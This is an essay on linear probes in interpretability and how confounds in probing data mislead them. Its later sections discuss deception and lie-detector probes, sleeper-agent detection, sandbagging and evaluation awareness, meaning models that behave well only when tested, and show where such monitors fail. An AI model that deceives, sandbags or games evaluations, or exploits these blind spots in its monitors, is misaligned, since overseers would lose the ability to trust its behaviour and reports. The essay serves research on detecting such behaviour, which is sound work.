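# Linear Probes and Spurious Correlations: How Probes Mislead and What a Better Measure of Information in Activations Would Need

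## What a linear probe does and what its score is taken to show

A linear probe is a small statistical model that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to predict some property of the network's input, such as the part of speech of a word, the truth of a statement or the position of an agent in a maze. Probing is among the most common methods in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. If the probe predicts well, researchers usually conclude that the network contains information about the property, and they often conclude much more. Training a probe is easy and takes little compute, but it is much harder to work out what its score means.

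### The procedure

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes a new list to the next layer. The list at one layer for one input is called the activations. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has a separate list for each token at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, each list holds 4,096 numbers and can be pictured as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property measures how far each point lies along one direction in that space.

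To build a probe, a researcher collects inputs and labels each one with the value of the target, the property the probe should predict. The researcher then runs every input through the network, saves the activations from a chosen layer and fits the probe to predict the labels from them, holding out some inputs to test it. The network stays frozen, so fitting changes only the probe's weights. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) wrote the resulting score as a function of the probe, the network, the data that trained the network and the data that trained the probe, though people tend to quote it as a fact about the network alone.

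Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, illustrate the choices involved. For a deception probe, they used each of 306 true facts twice, once after an instruction that the assistant is honest and once after an instruction that it is deceptive. They cut off the assistant's answer five words before its end ("The planet Pluto was reclassified as"), so that it could still end truthfully or falsely. The probe receives only the activations over this fragment, which is worded identically in both versions, because a probe that also had access to the instruction could simply detect the word "deceptive". Since the fragment covers several tokens, they also had to decide whether to use the last token, an average over all of them or a weighting that the probe learns.

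### Two common probes and their scores

For a target with two values the usual choice is logistic regression. With $h$ for the activations, it computes

$$p(y=1\mid h)=\sigma(w^\top h+b),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

so it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds everything up and squashes the sum into a probability. Fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

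The sum penalises confident mistakes heavily. The $\lambda$ term keeps the weights small, which matters because several thousand free weights can fit a few hundred examples by chance. For a numerical target, such as a coordinate, researchers predict $\hat y=w^\top h+b$ and minimise squared error instead. Adding the same penalty gives ridge regression. *From Memories to Maps* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning inside transformers, used this method on agents in grid worlds and tree-shaped mazes. Angles need special treatment in regression, because $\pi$ and $-\pi$ are the same direction but far apart as numbers.

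The other common probe needs no optimisation at all. It takes the average activations of the positive examples, subtracts the average of the negative ones and uses the difference as its direction:

$$\theta=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-},\qquad \text{score}(h)=\theta^\top h .$$

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call a probe based on the difference of means a mass-mean probe, and used it to look for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. The difference of means depends only on the centres of the two groups, whereas logistic regression uses every training example. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that logistic regression can therefore separate the groups better when the line between their centres separates them poorly. The two methods can thus give different directions for the same activations and labels, which is a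 reason to be a little wary of phrases like "the truth direction".

Accuracy, the share of test inputs that the probe classifies correctly, is the most familiar score. It depends on where one sets the cut-off between yes and no, and on how common each answer is: if 90% of the examples are negative, a probe that always answers no is 90% accurate. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids both problems. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If two positives score 3 and 1 and two negatives score 2 and 0, the positive wins in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Bajwa and Poesio preferred it to accuracy because no single cut-off suits both kinds of probe, or both familiar and unfamiliar data. For numerical targets the usual score is

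$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average $\bar y$.

### Where the method came from, and why linear

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces probing back to neuroscientists in the 2000s, who applied linear classifiers to brain scans to work out what a person's brain activity represented at a given moment. In language research, Belinkov starts the history in 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent words. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight probed a translation system to find out how much grammar it had learned without having any built in. Other groups then trained classifiers to predict properties such as sentence length and tense from sentence embeddings.

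The name "probe" comes from computer vision. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network and compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at many points at once. In one such network, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost without interruption, from 99% at the raw image to 31% at the deepest block they measured.

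Later layers give better predictions even though they can't contain more information about the image than earlier ones. Each layer can only use what the previous layer passes on, so information can be lost but never gained (the data processing inequality states this formally). Alain and Bengio argued that the form of the information matters as well as its content. They printed the raw bytes of an image file next to the picture of a lion that the bytes encode. The bytes contain at least as much information as the picture, but a person could not quickly recognize the lion from them. The final layer of an image classifier is linear, so training pushes the layers below it to arrange information in a form that a weighted sum can use.

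The main argument for linear probes is that a weighted sum can compute very little, so if it recovers the target, the network has presumably done most of the computation already. A more powerful probe might compute the target itself from pieces of information that the network never combines. Linear probes are also practical to train, because fitting a linear classifier is a convex problem and cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

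The argument has a gap, because a linear probe's accuracy can improve from layer to layer even when the network has learned nothing. When Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before any training, its random layers already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A low score does not establish that information is absent, either. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that a linear probe may miss information that the activations contain in some other form.

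### Decodable, represented, used

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from a good probe score. Belinkov found that they used words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability", often without defining them. In some early work, researchers took a successful linear probe to reveal features that the network relies on.

A target is *decodable* if a specified kind of readout can predict it from the activations. It is *represented* if an internal state tracks the target itself, including in cases where its usual correlations with other variables do not hold. It is *used* if changing the information inside the network changes the network's behaviour in the way one would expect from the target's meaning. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, uses the height of a red mug as an example.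 A linear probe that predicts the height on new scenes of the same kind as its training scenes shows what the study calls weak decodability. But if the gripper was holding the mug in every scene, the probe may be reading the gripper's height, and only scenes with the mug on the table and the gripper in the air could show whether the network represents the mug's height. To test for use, one edits the activations to encode a higher mug and checks whether the arm reaches higher.

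An ordinary probe score is direct evidence for the first claim only. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best direction for detecting a behaviour can differ from the best one for influencing it, even within one model. They tested each direction as a detector and also added it to the activations to steer the model towards the behaviour. For deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, logistic regression detected best and the difference of means steered best, while for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) the reverse was true. The best layer for steering could also be much earlier than the best layer for detection.

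### Harding's criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding took three conditions for representation that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and made each one testable.

The *information* claim is that the activations carry information about the property. A probe that predicts the property well on unseen inputs is enough to establish it.

*Use* requires that the system draws on that information to perform its task. The test is to remove the information from the activations, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, a model that must continue "the man with the children" with a verb might put 99% of its probability on "is". If an edit removes the information that the subject is singular, the model should split its probability between "is" and "are". If it switches to "was" instead,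 the edit has damaged something other than number.

*Misrepresentation* requires that the activations could in principle represent the property incorrectly. Harding's example is a model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, supposedly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test that explanation, a researcher can shift the activations towards "noun" and see whether the classification improves.

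Probes matter for all of these tests because nobody can directly observe how the later layers decode a property. Harding treats successful probes as stand-ins for the network's own readout, and asks that an edit change the predictions of every plausible stand-in. Experiments can only approximate this, so the evidence is a matter of degree. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

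A hypothetical network shows how *Information* can hold while the other two fail. The network classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and its last hidden layer has two activations. The first, $h_1$, measures the review's tone, and the second, $h_2$, is its word count, left over from earlier processing. The output depends only on $h_1$ because the weight on $h_2$ is zero. A researcher wants to know if the network represents whether a review was written by a professional critic or an amateur. In the researcher's dataset, 95% of the critics' reviews are longer than 300 words and 95% of the amateurs' reviews are shorter. A probe that reads $h_2$ is about 95% accurate on held-out reviews, so the activations carry information about authorship.

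If we set $h_2$ to the same value for every review, the probe can no longer tell critics from amateurs, but the network's ratings don't change, so *Use* fails. The probe also misclassifies a short review by a critic as amateur work. Raising $h_2$ corrects the probe's answer but doesn't improve any rating, because the error was only in the probe. Authorship is therefore decodable in this dataset, but the network doesn't represent or use it.

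If $h_2$ had a nonzero weight, edits along the probe's direction would change the ratings, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network uses authorship when it uses length. Harding's requirement that an edit leave other properties unchanged is meant to prevent this inference. No edit could meet that requirement here, because the probe reads only length.

### Targets that describe an environment

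Many recent probing studies use targets that describe the world a model deals with. For an agent in a maze, a full description of one moment would list every wall, the colour of every tile, the number of steps so far and the agent's cell. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a state abstraction as a function $\phi: S\to S_\phi$ that maps each full state to an abstract state and may discard information. The function $\phi(s)=(x,y)$, for instance, keeps only the agent's column and row, so its value changes when the agent moves but not when the tiles are repainted.

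An *environment abstraction* is a summary variable of this kind that discards detail and keeps what matters for prediction or action. A board position in chess is another example. A probe for an environment abstraction has $\phi(s)$ as its target, and some evidence suggests that such targets can be decoded. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) cites earlier work in which transformers that had learned to solve mazes represented the maze's connections linearly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained a nonlinear probe on a language model agent in grid worlds. The probe found 83–99% of the goal cells and 72–100% of the agent cells, but it also marked neighbouring cells, so the recovered map was coarse. Abstractions of the same environment also tend to be correlated. For example, if the exit is always in the same corner,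 the agent's position and its distance from the exit are hard to tell apart.

### What rides on the answer

Researchers use probes to support claims about what models know. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a classifier that Bürger and colleagues trained on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, which labelled simple statements as true or false with 94% accuracy. It concludes that the model is already determining the truth of a statement in its early to middle layers. This is a stronger claim than that truth can be decoded from those layers. Marks and Tegmark point out that some earlier truth probes failed on statements containing the word "not", which suggests those probes were detecting something that merely accompanies truth in their training data.

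Probes also serve as alarms. They reuse activations that the model computes anyway, and Bajwa and Poesio cite a probe for high-stakes conversations that performed about as well as specially trained language-model monitors with as little as a millionth of the computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a test on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. A probe built from the difference in mean activations between "yes" and "no" answers to generic questions, such as whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%. Barez and colleagues argue that the information only has to be decodable for an alarm to work, so doubts about whether the model uses it do not count against the alarm.

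That seems right as long as whatever the probe detects is still present when the alarm is needed. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested this for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) by filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts and written reasoning. The probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

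## Confounds in the probing data

Suppose that a target has two values and that a confound agrees with it on 95% of the examples. A probe that reads the confound perfectly, and nothing else, then scores 95% on the target. Out of 1,000 test examples, 950 fit either explanation, and only the other 50 distinguish a probe for the target from a probe for the confound. The overall score is a weighted average:

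$$\text{accuracy}=0.95\,A_{\text{agree}}+0.05\,A_{\text{disagree}}.$$

A probe that reads the target perfectly has $A_{\text{agree}}=A_{\text{disagree}}=1$, while one that reads the confound perfectly has $A_{\text{agree}}=1$ and $A_{\text{disagree}}=0$. Their overall accuracies differ by only five points, and noise can easily reverse their order. A probe that reads the target but is right only 93% of the time would rank below the perfect confound probe, which is right 95% of the time. On the 50 examples where target and confound disagree, the target probe would score 93% and the confound probe 0%, so accuracy on those examples is the number to look at. If target and confound agree on every example, this accuracy can't be measured, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

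The same arithmetic explains scores below chance. If the confound agrees with the target only 5% of the time in a new dataset, a probe that reads the confound perfectly scores 5%. A probe that had found no signal would score about 50%, so a score far below that usually means the probe has found a feature whose correlation with the target is reversed in the new dataset.

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode brain scans. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (2019) notes that it remains ambiguous which source of information drives a decoder's performance.

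### A perfect score for "reasoning mode"

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, has separate internal representations for deduction (applying rules), induction (generalising from observations) and abduction (finding the best explanation). They labelled 250 formal logic problems from LogiQA 2.0 as deductive, 250 science questions from ARC-Challenge as inductive, and 250 problems from αNLI, where the model picks the hypothesis that best explains two observations, as abductive. Each label therefore corresponded to exactly one benchmark, which is standard practice and which they copied deliberately.

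A linear probe at layer 32 predicted the reasoning mode with 100% accuracy in cross-validation. The three groups also formed well-separated clusters, which researchers often present as evidence of distinct mechanisms.

Sahoo and colleagues then checked this result in four stages. First, they trained the same kind of probe to predict which benchmark a problem came from. It also scored 100%, which was inevitable because each mode corresponds to exactly one benchmark. Second, they tried to predict the mode from the number of answer options alone, which is two in αNLI and four in the other benchmarks. They report 33.3% accuracy, which is chance. This figure is odd, since a classifier that answers "abductive" for two options and "deductive" for four would be right on 500 of the 750 problems. Third, they dropped αNLI so that every remaining problem had four options, and the probe still separated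 LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly. Finally, they used ridge regression to predict the activations from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new probe on the residuals. Its accuracy was about 33.5%.

They conclude that format explains the entire separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning remains. The first part may well be true, but the regression can't establish either part. Regressing on the benchmark amounts to subtracting from each problem the average activations of its benchmark, which leaves three groups with the same average, namely zero. Each benchmark supplied exactly one label, so the three reasoning modes now have the same average too. To see what this does to a logistic probe, write $r_i$ for the residual of problem $i$ and $w_k$ for the probe's weights for mode $k$. With all weights at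 zero, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k}=-\sum_i\Big(\mathbf 1[y_i=k]-\tfrac13\Big)\,r_i=0,$$

because the residuals sum to zero within each mode and therefore also overall. The loss is convex, so a point with zero slope is the best fit, and a probe with zero weights can only guess. (The ridge penalty makes all this approximate.) The result would be the same if layer 32 contained a flawless record of the reasoning mode that had nothing to do with format, since the regression would credit that record to the benchmark and subtract it. Sahoo and colleagues admit among their limitations that the step may remove genuine signal. They leave for future work the milder version, which would regress out only option count and response length.

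Their other evidence is suggestive at best. They compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of the three modes, and the closest description was the intended one in 42.5% of cases, against 33.3% by chance. They treat this as a sign of one uniform strategy, but with several hundred reasoning traces, 42.5% is about five standard errors above chance. The topic of the problem might explain the excess, though, because they measured closeness with the model's own last-layer activations.

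They also steered the model as it retried problems it had got wrong, by adding the difference between two modes' average activations to its own. It solved 40.0% of the problems this way, against 31.7% when they added random directions of the same length. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the real one, which gives $p=(5+1)/(20+1)=0.286$. But the test used at most 15 problems, so it could have detected only a very large effect.

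So these 750 problems cannot show whether Qwen3-14B distinguishes kinds of reasoning. Testing that would require, for example, deductive and abductive problems that share a source and a format. Sahoo and colleagues recommend building such benchmarks.

### Clues in the words

The wording of individual inputs can also be a confound, as with the revealing text that *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* filtered out. The study also trained model organisms (models deliberately given a behaviour so that researchers can study it) that never put the behaviour into words. For bias, the probes' AUROC on these models was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluations. For sandbagging, it was 0.51, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.89.

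The obvious explanation is that the probes had been detecting text. A behaviour may also look different inside a model when it comes from training rather than from a prompt. *Did you lie?* found a similar drop when it tested lie detectors on 13 models that had learned to lie through training. The detectors worked better on more capable models when the lies were prompted, but every detector based on activations did much worse when the lies came from training. The two explanations can't be told apart from either study's headline numbers.

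Hiding the revealing tokens from the probe is not a complete safeguard, since the activations at one token also carry information about the tokens around it. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) trained small classifiers (with one hidden layer, so not linear) to name a neighbouring word, out of a vocabulary of 8,282, from the activations of a single token in BERT, an early language model from Google. Accuracy was 62.3% for the next word at layer 3 and 51.2% for the previous word at layer 2, compared with around 12% and 11% respectively before the first layer. For words three positions away, accuracy still reached 14.7%.

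This undermines the common argument that a probe with access to one word at a time cannot work out relations between words, so if it predicts a word's grammatical role, the network must have represented the role. Kunz and Kuhlmann propose an alternative, the *context-only hypothesis*, that the probe may use nothing except the identities of the neighbouring words. In their view, a study that claims to have found linguistic structure should be able to reject this hypothesis, and none of the usual baselines can. This standard is demanding, perhaps too demanding, because grammar depends on the neighbouring words and any real representation of it would overlap heavily with them.

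A probe can solve some test sets without information about neighbouring words. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets for edge probing, in which a classifier labels a word, a phrase or the relation between two phrases from the activations alone. In the three part-of-speech datasets, 90 to 98% of the test items had already appeared in the training data with only one label, so a lookup table could label them correctly.

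They removed these items and retested BERT, a similar model called RoBERTa, and randomly weighted copies of both. In 11 of the 17 datasets, accuracy fell further for the random copies than for the trained models. On one dataset for splitting sentences into phrases, for example, the linear probe lost 12% of its accuracy with the trained BERT and 25% with the random one. The gap between trained and random networks had been small at least partly because both could do the easy items. Critics had taken that small gap as a sign that probing measures little. Flawed data can therefore hide a real difference between networks as well as create a false one.

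### Truth probes and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested whether truth probes detect truth. They used Meta's LLaMA 30b to rebuild probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on simple statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. The probes were small networks with three hidden layers, so they could learn more complicated rules than a linear probe could.

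Probes that had never seen the set of scientific facts still classified 82.6% of them correctly from the last layer. When Levinstein and Herrmann negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 40.8%, and to 37.3% at two slightly earlier layers, which is worse than guessing. A probe would produce this pattern if it tracked how well the terms in a sentence go together. "Earth", "orbits" and "sun" belong together in both versions, but only the first is true.

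Adding the original, unnegated facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts only slightly, to between 52.6% and 60.1%.

They also tried contrast-consistent search, a method that uses no truth labels. It takes a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$ and trains a probe $p$ to minimise

$$\big(1-p(x^+)-p(x^-)\big)^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2 .$$

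The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, as they should if exactly one of the statements is true. The second term discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. But a probe can also achieve zero loss by giving 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one. The method normalises the two groups of activations separately to prevent this, but here the probe at the last layer still gave affirmative sentences 0.968 on average and negated ones 0.035. Its accuracy on truth ranged from 50% to 57% over the training runs, and 50% is the lowest accuracy this method can get.

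I think Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual argument is harder to answer than their experiments. To train a truth probe, a researcher needs statements with undisputed labels. Such statements tend to be commonly believed, easy to verify and socially acceptable as well as true, so "true and commonly believed" fits the labels just as well as "true". Requiring consistency doesn't help, because for any property $P$ of a sentence, the probability that it is true and has $P$ and the probability that it is false or lacks $P$ also sum to one. A better dataset can rule out some of these alternatives, but ruling out all of them would require reliable labels for the statements that people disagree about.

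The problem with negation turned out to be fixable. *Truth is universal*, the source of the 94% classifier by Bürger and colleagues, addressed it by training on negated statements alongside affirmative ones, and also reports 95% accuracy on more complex lies. It was still unclear what else such probes might be detecting.

### Deception probes in new settings

Deception probes are meant to work in situations their designers did not foresee, so generalisation matters more for them than for most probes. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-play scenarios and tested it on three other datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging. For comparison, they also trained probes directly on each of those three datasets.

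| Test set | AUROC, trained on role-play | AUROC, trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, "report" | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, "confirm" | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The right-hand column shows that the activations separate honest from deceptive responses in every domain, but the probe trained on the role-play data uses a direction that doesn't carry over to the other domains.

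To test whether role-play data could have produced a better direction, Yoo and Skapars split the activations into principal components, the directions along which the role-play activations vary most, and searched for a small set that transfers well. With only 8 to 15 components, a probe trained on role-play data nearly matched the probes trained on the target domains. However, the search used labels from the target domain to choose the components, so this result is an upper limit rather than a usable method. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full probe.

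A language model then described each component from the examples that activated it most and least, and rated how general it seemed. Using the 19 highest-rated components raised AUROC on the "report" set from 0.706 to 0.881 without any target data, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. These results come from one model and one training set.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured which choices in training a probe most affect its performance. They used a design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in which a probe learns to distinguish activations on the same facts after honest and deceptive instructions. They trained 2,000 of these probes on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, varying the instructions, facts, layer and choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.5% for the facts,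 2.7% for the layer and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the wording of the instructions explained 71.0%.

Natarajan and colleagues take this to mean that the probes detect an intention to deceive, and that different wordings pick out different kinds of intention. Their tests partly support this. They wrote an instruction pair and a matching test set for each of 16 types of deception, from white lies to forgery, and for 8 of the types the matching probe was among the best three. But the variance would look the same if each probe picked up whatever its instruction leaves in the activations, whether that is an intention or something incidental.

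The default wording had an AUROC of 0.374, again below chance, on one set of questions that put a model under pressure to lie about facts it knows. The best specialised wording reached 0.697. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose job is to protect the company's reputation. It answers a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the default probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe flags truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

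von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this kind of suspicion directly. They built three datasets in which truth and a suspected confound point in opposite directions:

- *Likelihood*: earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model finds a wrong answer more probable than a right one.
- *Persona belief*: the model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, with no instruction to say so.
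- *Compliance*: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer breaks the instruction, "(13)", and the wrong one follows it, "[11]".

They also had models play 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses from three models. A probe could do well on these responses by detecting the character's prompt, so they placed both the truthful and the false answer after the same character's prompt. The table gives the AUROC of four earlier kinds of linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B.

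| What the probe's training data contrasts | Same character | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, some negated, in a chat format | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after honest and dishonest instructions | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest and false replies | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |

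In the last column, these probes rank wrong answers that follow the instruction above right answers that break it, and in some rows they do so almost every time. This fits the Boeing example. Only one of the earlier probes in the study scored above 0.5 for compliance, and its scores were reversed on several other tests.

Whether a probe succeeds in the "same character" column depends on what it is meant to detect. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says in its default role as an assistant. If the goal were instead to detect whether a character is sincere, a probe that follows the character's beliefs would count as a success. The compliance test doesn't have this ambiguity because no one in it believes that 7 + 6 is 11.

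### Probes for "being tested"

Researchers also study whether models can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness. A model with this ability might behave well only when it is being tested. Probes for evaluation awareness usually contrast benchmark questions with chat messages, which differ in many ways besides whether the model is being tested.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using benchmark questions and real chat messages of similar length. She then had another model rewrite the chat messages as multiple-choice questions and structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as evaluation. Rewriting the messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect. Devbunova also tested the probe on conversational prompts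 taken from the opening lines of a dialogue benchmark, and it classified none of them as evaluation. The probe had apparently learned to recognise the layout of an exam question.

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) held the task text fixed and varied only the words around it. He wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use, then computed a difference-of-means direction for each of the 36 pairs, or wrappers. Two directions built from the same wrapper but different tasks were nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction. Directions from different wrappers had an average cosine of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees.

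The choice of wrapper also determines whether probe scores appear to rise or fall with model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and score ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 depending on the wrapper, with 21 wrappers giving a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Two published studies had reported opposite signs, and both results fall within this range. A correlation over four models is weak evidence, but Noël recomputed the trends on separate halves of the test items and the results largely agreed, so the differences between wrappers are not just noise. Two other model families also gave both signs.

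More test items would not have solved this. Noël computed a reliability coefficient, which is 1 when neither the wrapper nor the sample of items affects how the models compare. For a single wrapper it was 0.018. With unlimited items it would rise to only 0.021, but with unlimited wrappers it would rise to 0.541. Another problem is that simple word counts separate the test set's two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. These results concern only what the usual score measures, and Noël notes that they don't show whether models represent being evaluated.

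### Repairing the data

The most direct remedy is to match the examples so that the two classes differ in the target and as little else as possible. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) did this for demographic groups by placing pairs such as "man" and "woman" in 340 identical sentence contexts. It also kept both members of a pair, and all sentences with the same context, on the same side of the train-test split, so a probe could not score better by having been trained on a test context. A probe could still succeed by detecting the word "woman", which may not be what the researcher wants to measure.

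Matching is harder when the target cannot change by itself. Turning a true reply into a false one also changes how likely the reply is and whether it follows the prompt. For example, the probe in the bottom row of the lie detector table was trained on 129,776 replies, with honest and dishonest replies to the same prompts, and still scored 0.032 on compliance.

A researcher who knows the confound can train the probe on every combination of confound and target. Devbunova trained a second probe on all four combinations of context and format. It classified 7.2% of the reformatted chat messages as evaluation, compared with 94.5% for the first probe, and correctly classified all of the conversational test prompts.

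I doubt that this is a complete repair. Every "ordinary use" prompt, whatever its format, came from the same collection of chats, and every "evaluation" prompt came from a benchmark. Context therefore still coincides with source, as reasoning mode did for Sahoo and colleagues. I don't see how the first line of an everyday dialogue could reveal that a test is under way, so a perfect score on those lines makes me suspect that the probe detects which dataset a prompt came from. Rewriting prompts can also introduce clues. Devbunova's early rewrites sometimes included answers by accident, and removing those answers raised the original probe's false-alarm rate from 55–70% to 94–95%.

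Researchers can test probes on held-out domains without first listing the confounds they suspect. *How well do truth probes generalise?* trained about 1,500 linear probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers, and tested each on the other datasets. From layer 13 upwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the test dataset. The probe that generalised best recovered 92.8% on average. These results are encouraging, but random guessing on yes-or-no questions would recover at least 50% by the same measure.

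Testing a probe on a new domain exposes a confound only if the confound relates to truth differently there. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes passed a test on a new topic but later failed on negated sentences. The topic test did not reveal this failure because none of the topics contained many negated sentences. The discussion under *How well do truth probes generalise?* offers a sharper test, using two negated datasets in which truth and likelihood are strongly anti-correlated for LLaMA-2-70B (−0.63 and −0.89). Truth probes often generalise to these datasets, and those that do must be detecting something other than likelihood.

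Researchers who cannot collect new data often regress the confound out of the activations. How much this removes depends on the agreement between confound and target. Let both take the values $\pm1$ equally often, and let the activations be $h=a\,y+b\,c+\varepsilon$, where $y$ is the target, $c$ the confound, $a$ and $b$ the directions that encode them, and $\varepsilon$ unrelated noise. If $y$ and $c$ agree on 95% of examples, their correlation is $0.95-0.05=0.9$. Regressing $h$ on $c$ and subtracting the prediction leaves

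$$r=a\,(y-0.9\,c)+\varepsilon .$$

The target's signal falls to a tenth of its original strength where target and confound agree and rises to 1.9 times where they disagree, so the probe depends almost entirely on the 5% of examples that were informative to begin with. At full agreement the bracket becomes $y-c=0$ and no signal remains, as happened with the reasoning modes. The method can also remove too little, because it removes only what a linear function of the confound predicts. If the activations depend nonlinearly on text length, some of the length information remains.

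A more aggressive remedy is to include training examples in which the confound predicts the wrong label. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on affirmative statements, negated statements, and on questions that the model was told to answer incorrectly. For those questions, the wrong answer is both compliant and by far the more likely one. The new probe scored 1.000 on all three confound tests for Llama 3.3 70B, which is unsurprising given how they chose the data. Its score of 0.976 on truthful and false answers from the same character is better evidence, because its training data contained no such characters. However, likelihood and compliance also predict the wrong label in that test.

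A probe can pass the three tests and still fail on other data. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on likelihood, persona belief and compliance, but scored 0.171 on the answers from the same character. von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other confounds they have not identified.

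## Why a trained probe leans on correlated features, and how to inspect what it learned

A linear probe can put weight on a confound even when the network represents the target perfectly and the confound doesn't improve the probe's accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this for the max-margin classifier, a close relative of logistic regression, in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They were mainly interested in methods that use a probe to delete a concept from a network's activations, because a probe that mixes two features causes these methods to damage both. But the proof is about the probe itself, so it also matters to anyone who interprets a probe's direction.

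### A correlated feature can widen the margin

With thousands of activations per example and only a few hundred examples, many directions classify every training example correctly. A max-margin classifier chooses the direction with the largest margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. Logistic regression tends towards the same direction if the classes are separable, nothing penalises large weights and training runs for long enough.

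Write the activations as $h=(h_t,h_c)$, where $h_t$ holds the coordinates that respond to the target and $h_c$ those that respond to the confound. Lemma 3.1 of Kumar and colleagues makes three assumptions about a frozen network whose activations are centred at zero:

- The target and the confound have separate coordinates, as the notation suggests.
- A linear classifier that uses only $h_t$ can label every training example correctly.
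- Take the max-margin classifier that uses only $h_t$, and look at its margin points, the training examples closest to its boundary. Some direction within $h_c$ also labels these particular points correctly.

The max-margin classifier trained on all of $h$ then gives the confound a nonzero weight. The first two assumptions are close to the best case for a clean probe. The third applies only to the margin points, so the result holds even if the confound is useless on every other example.

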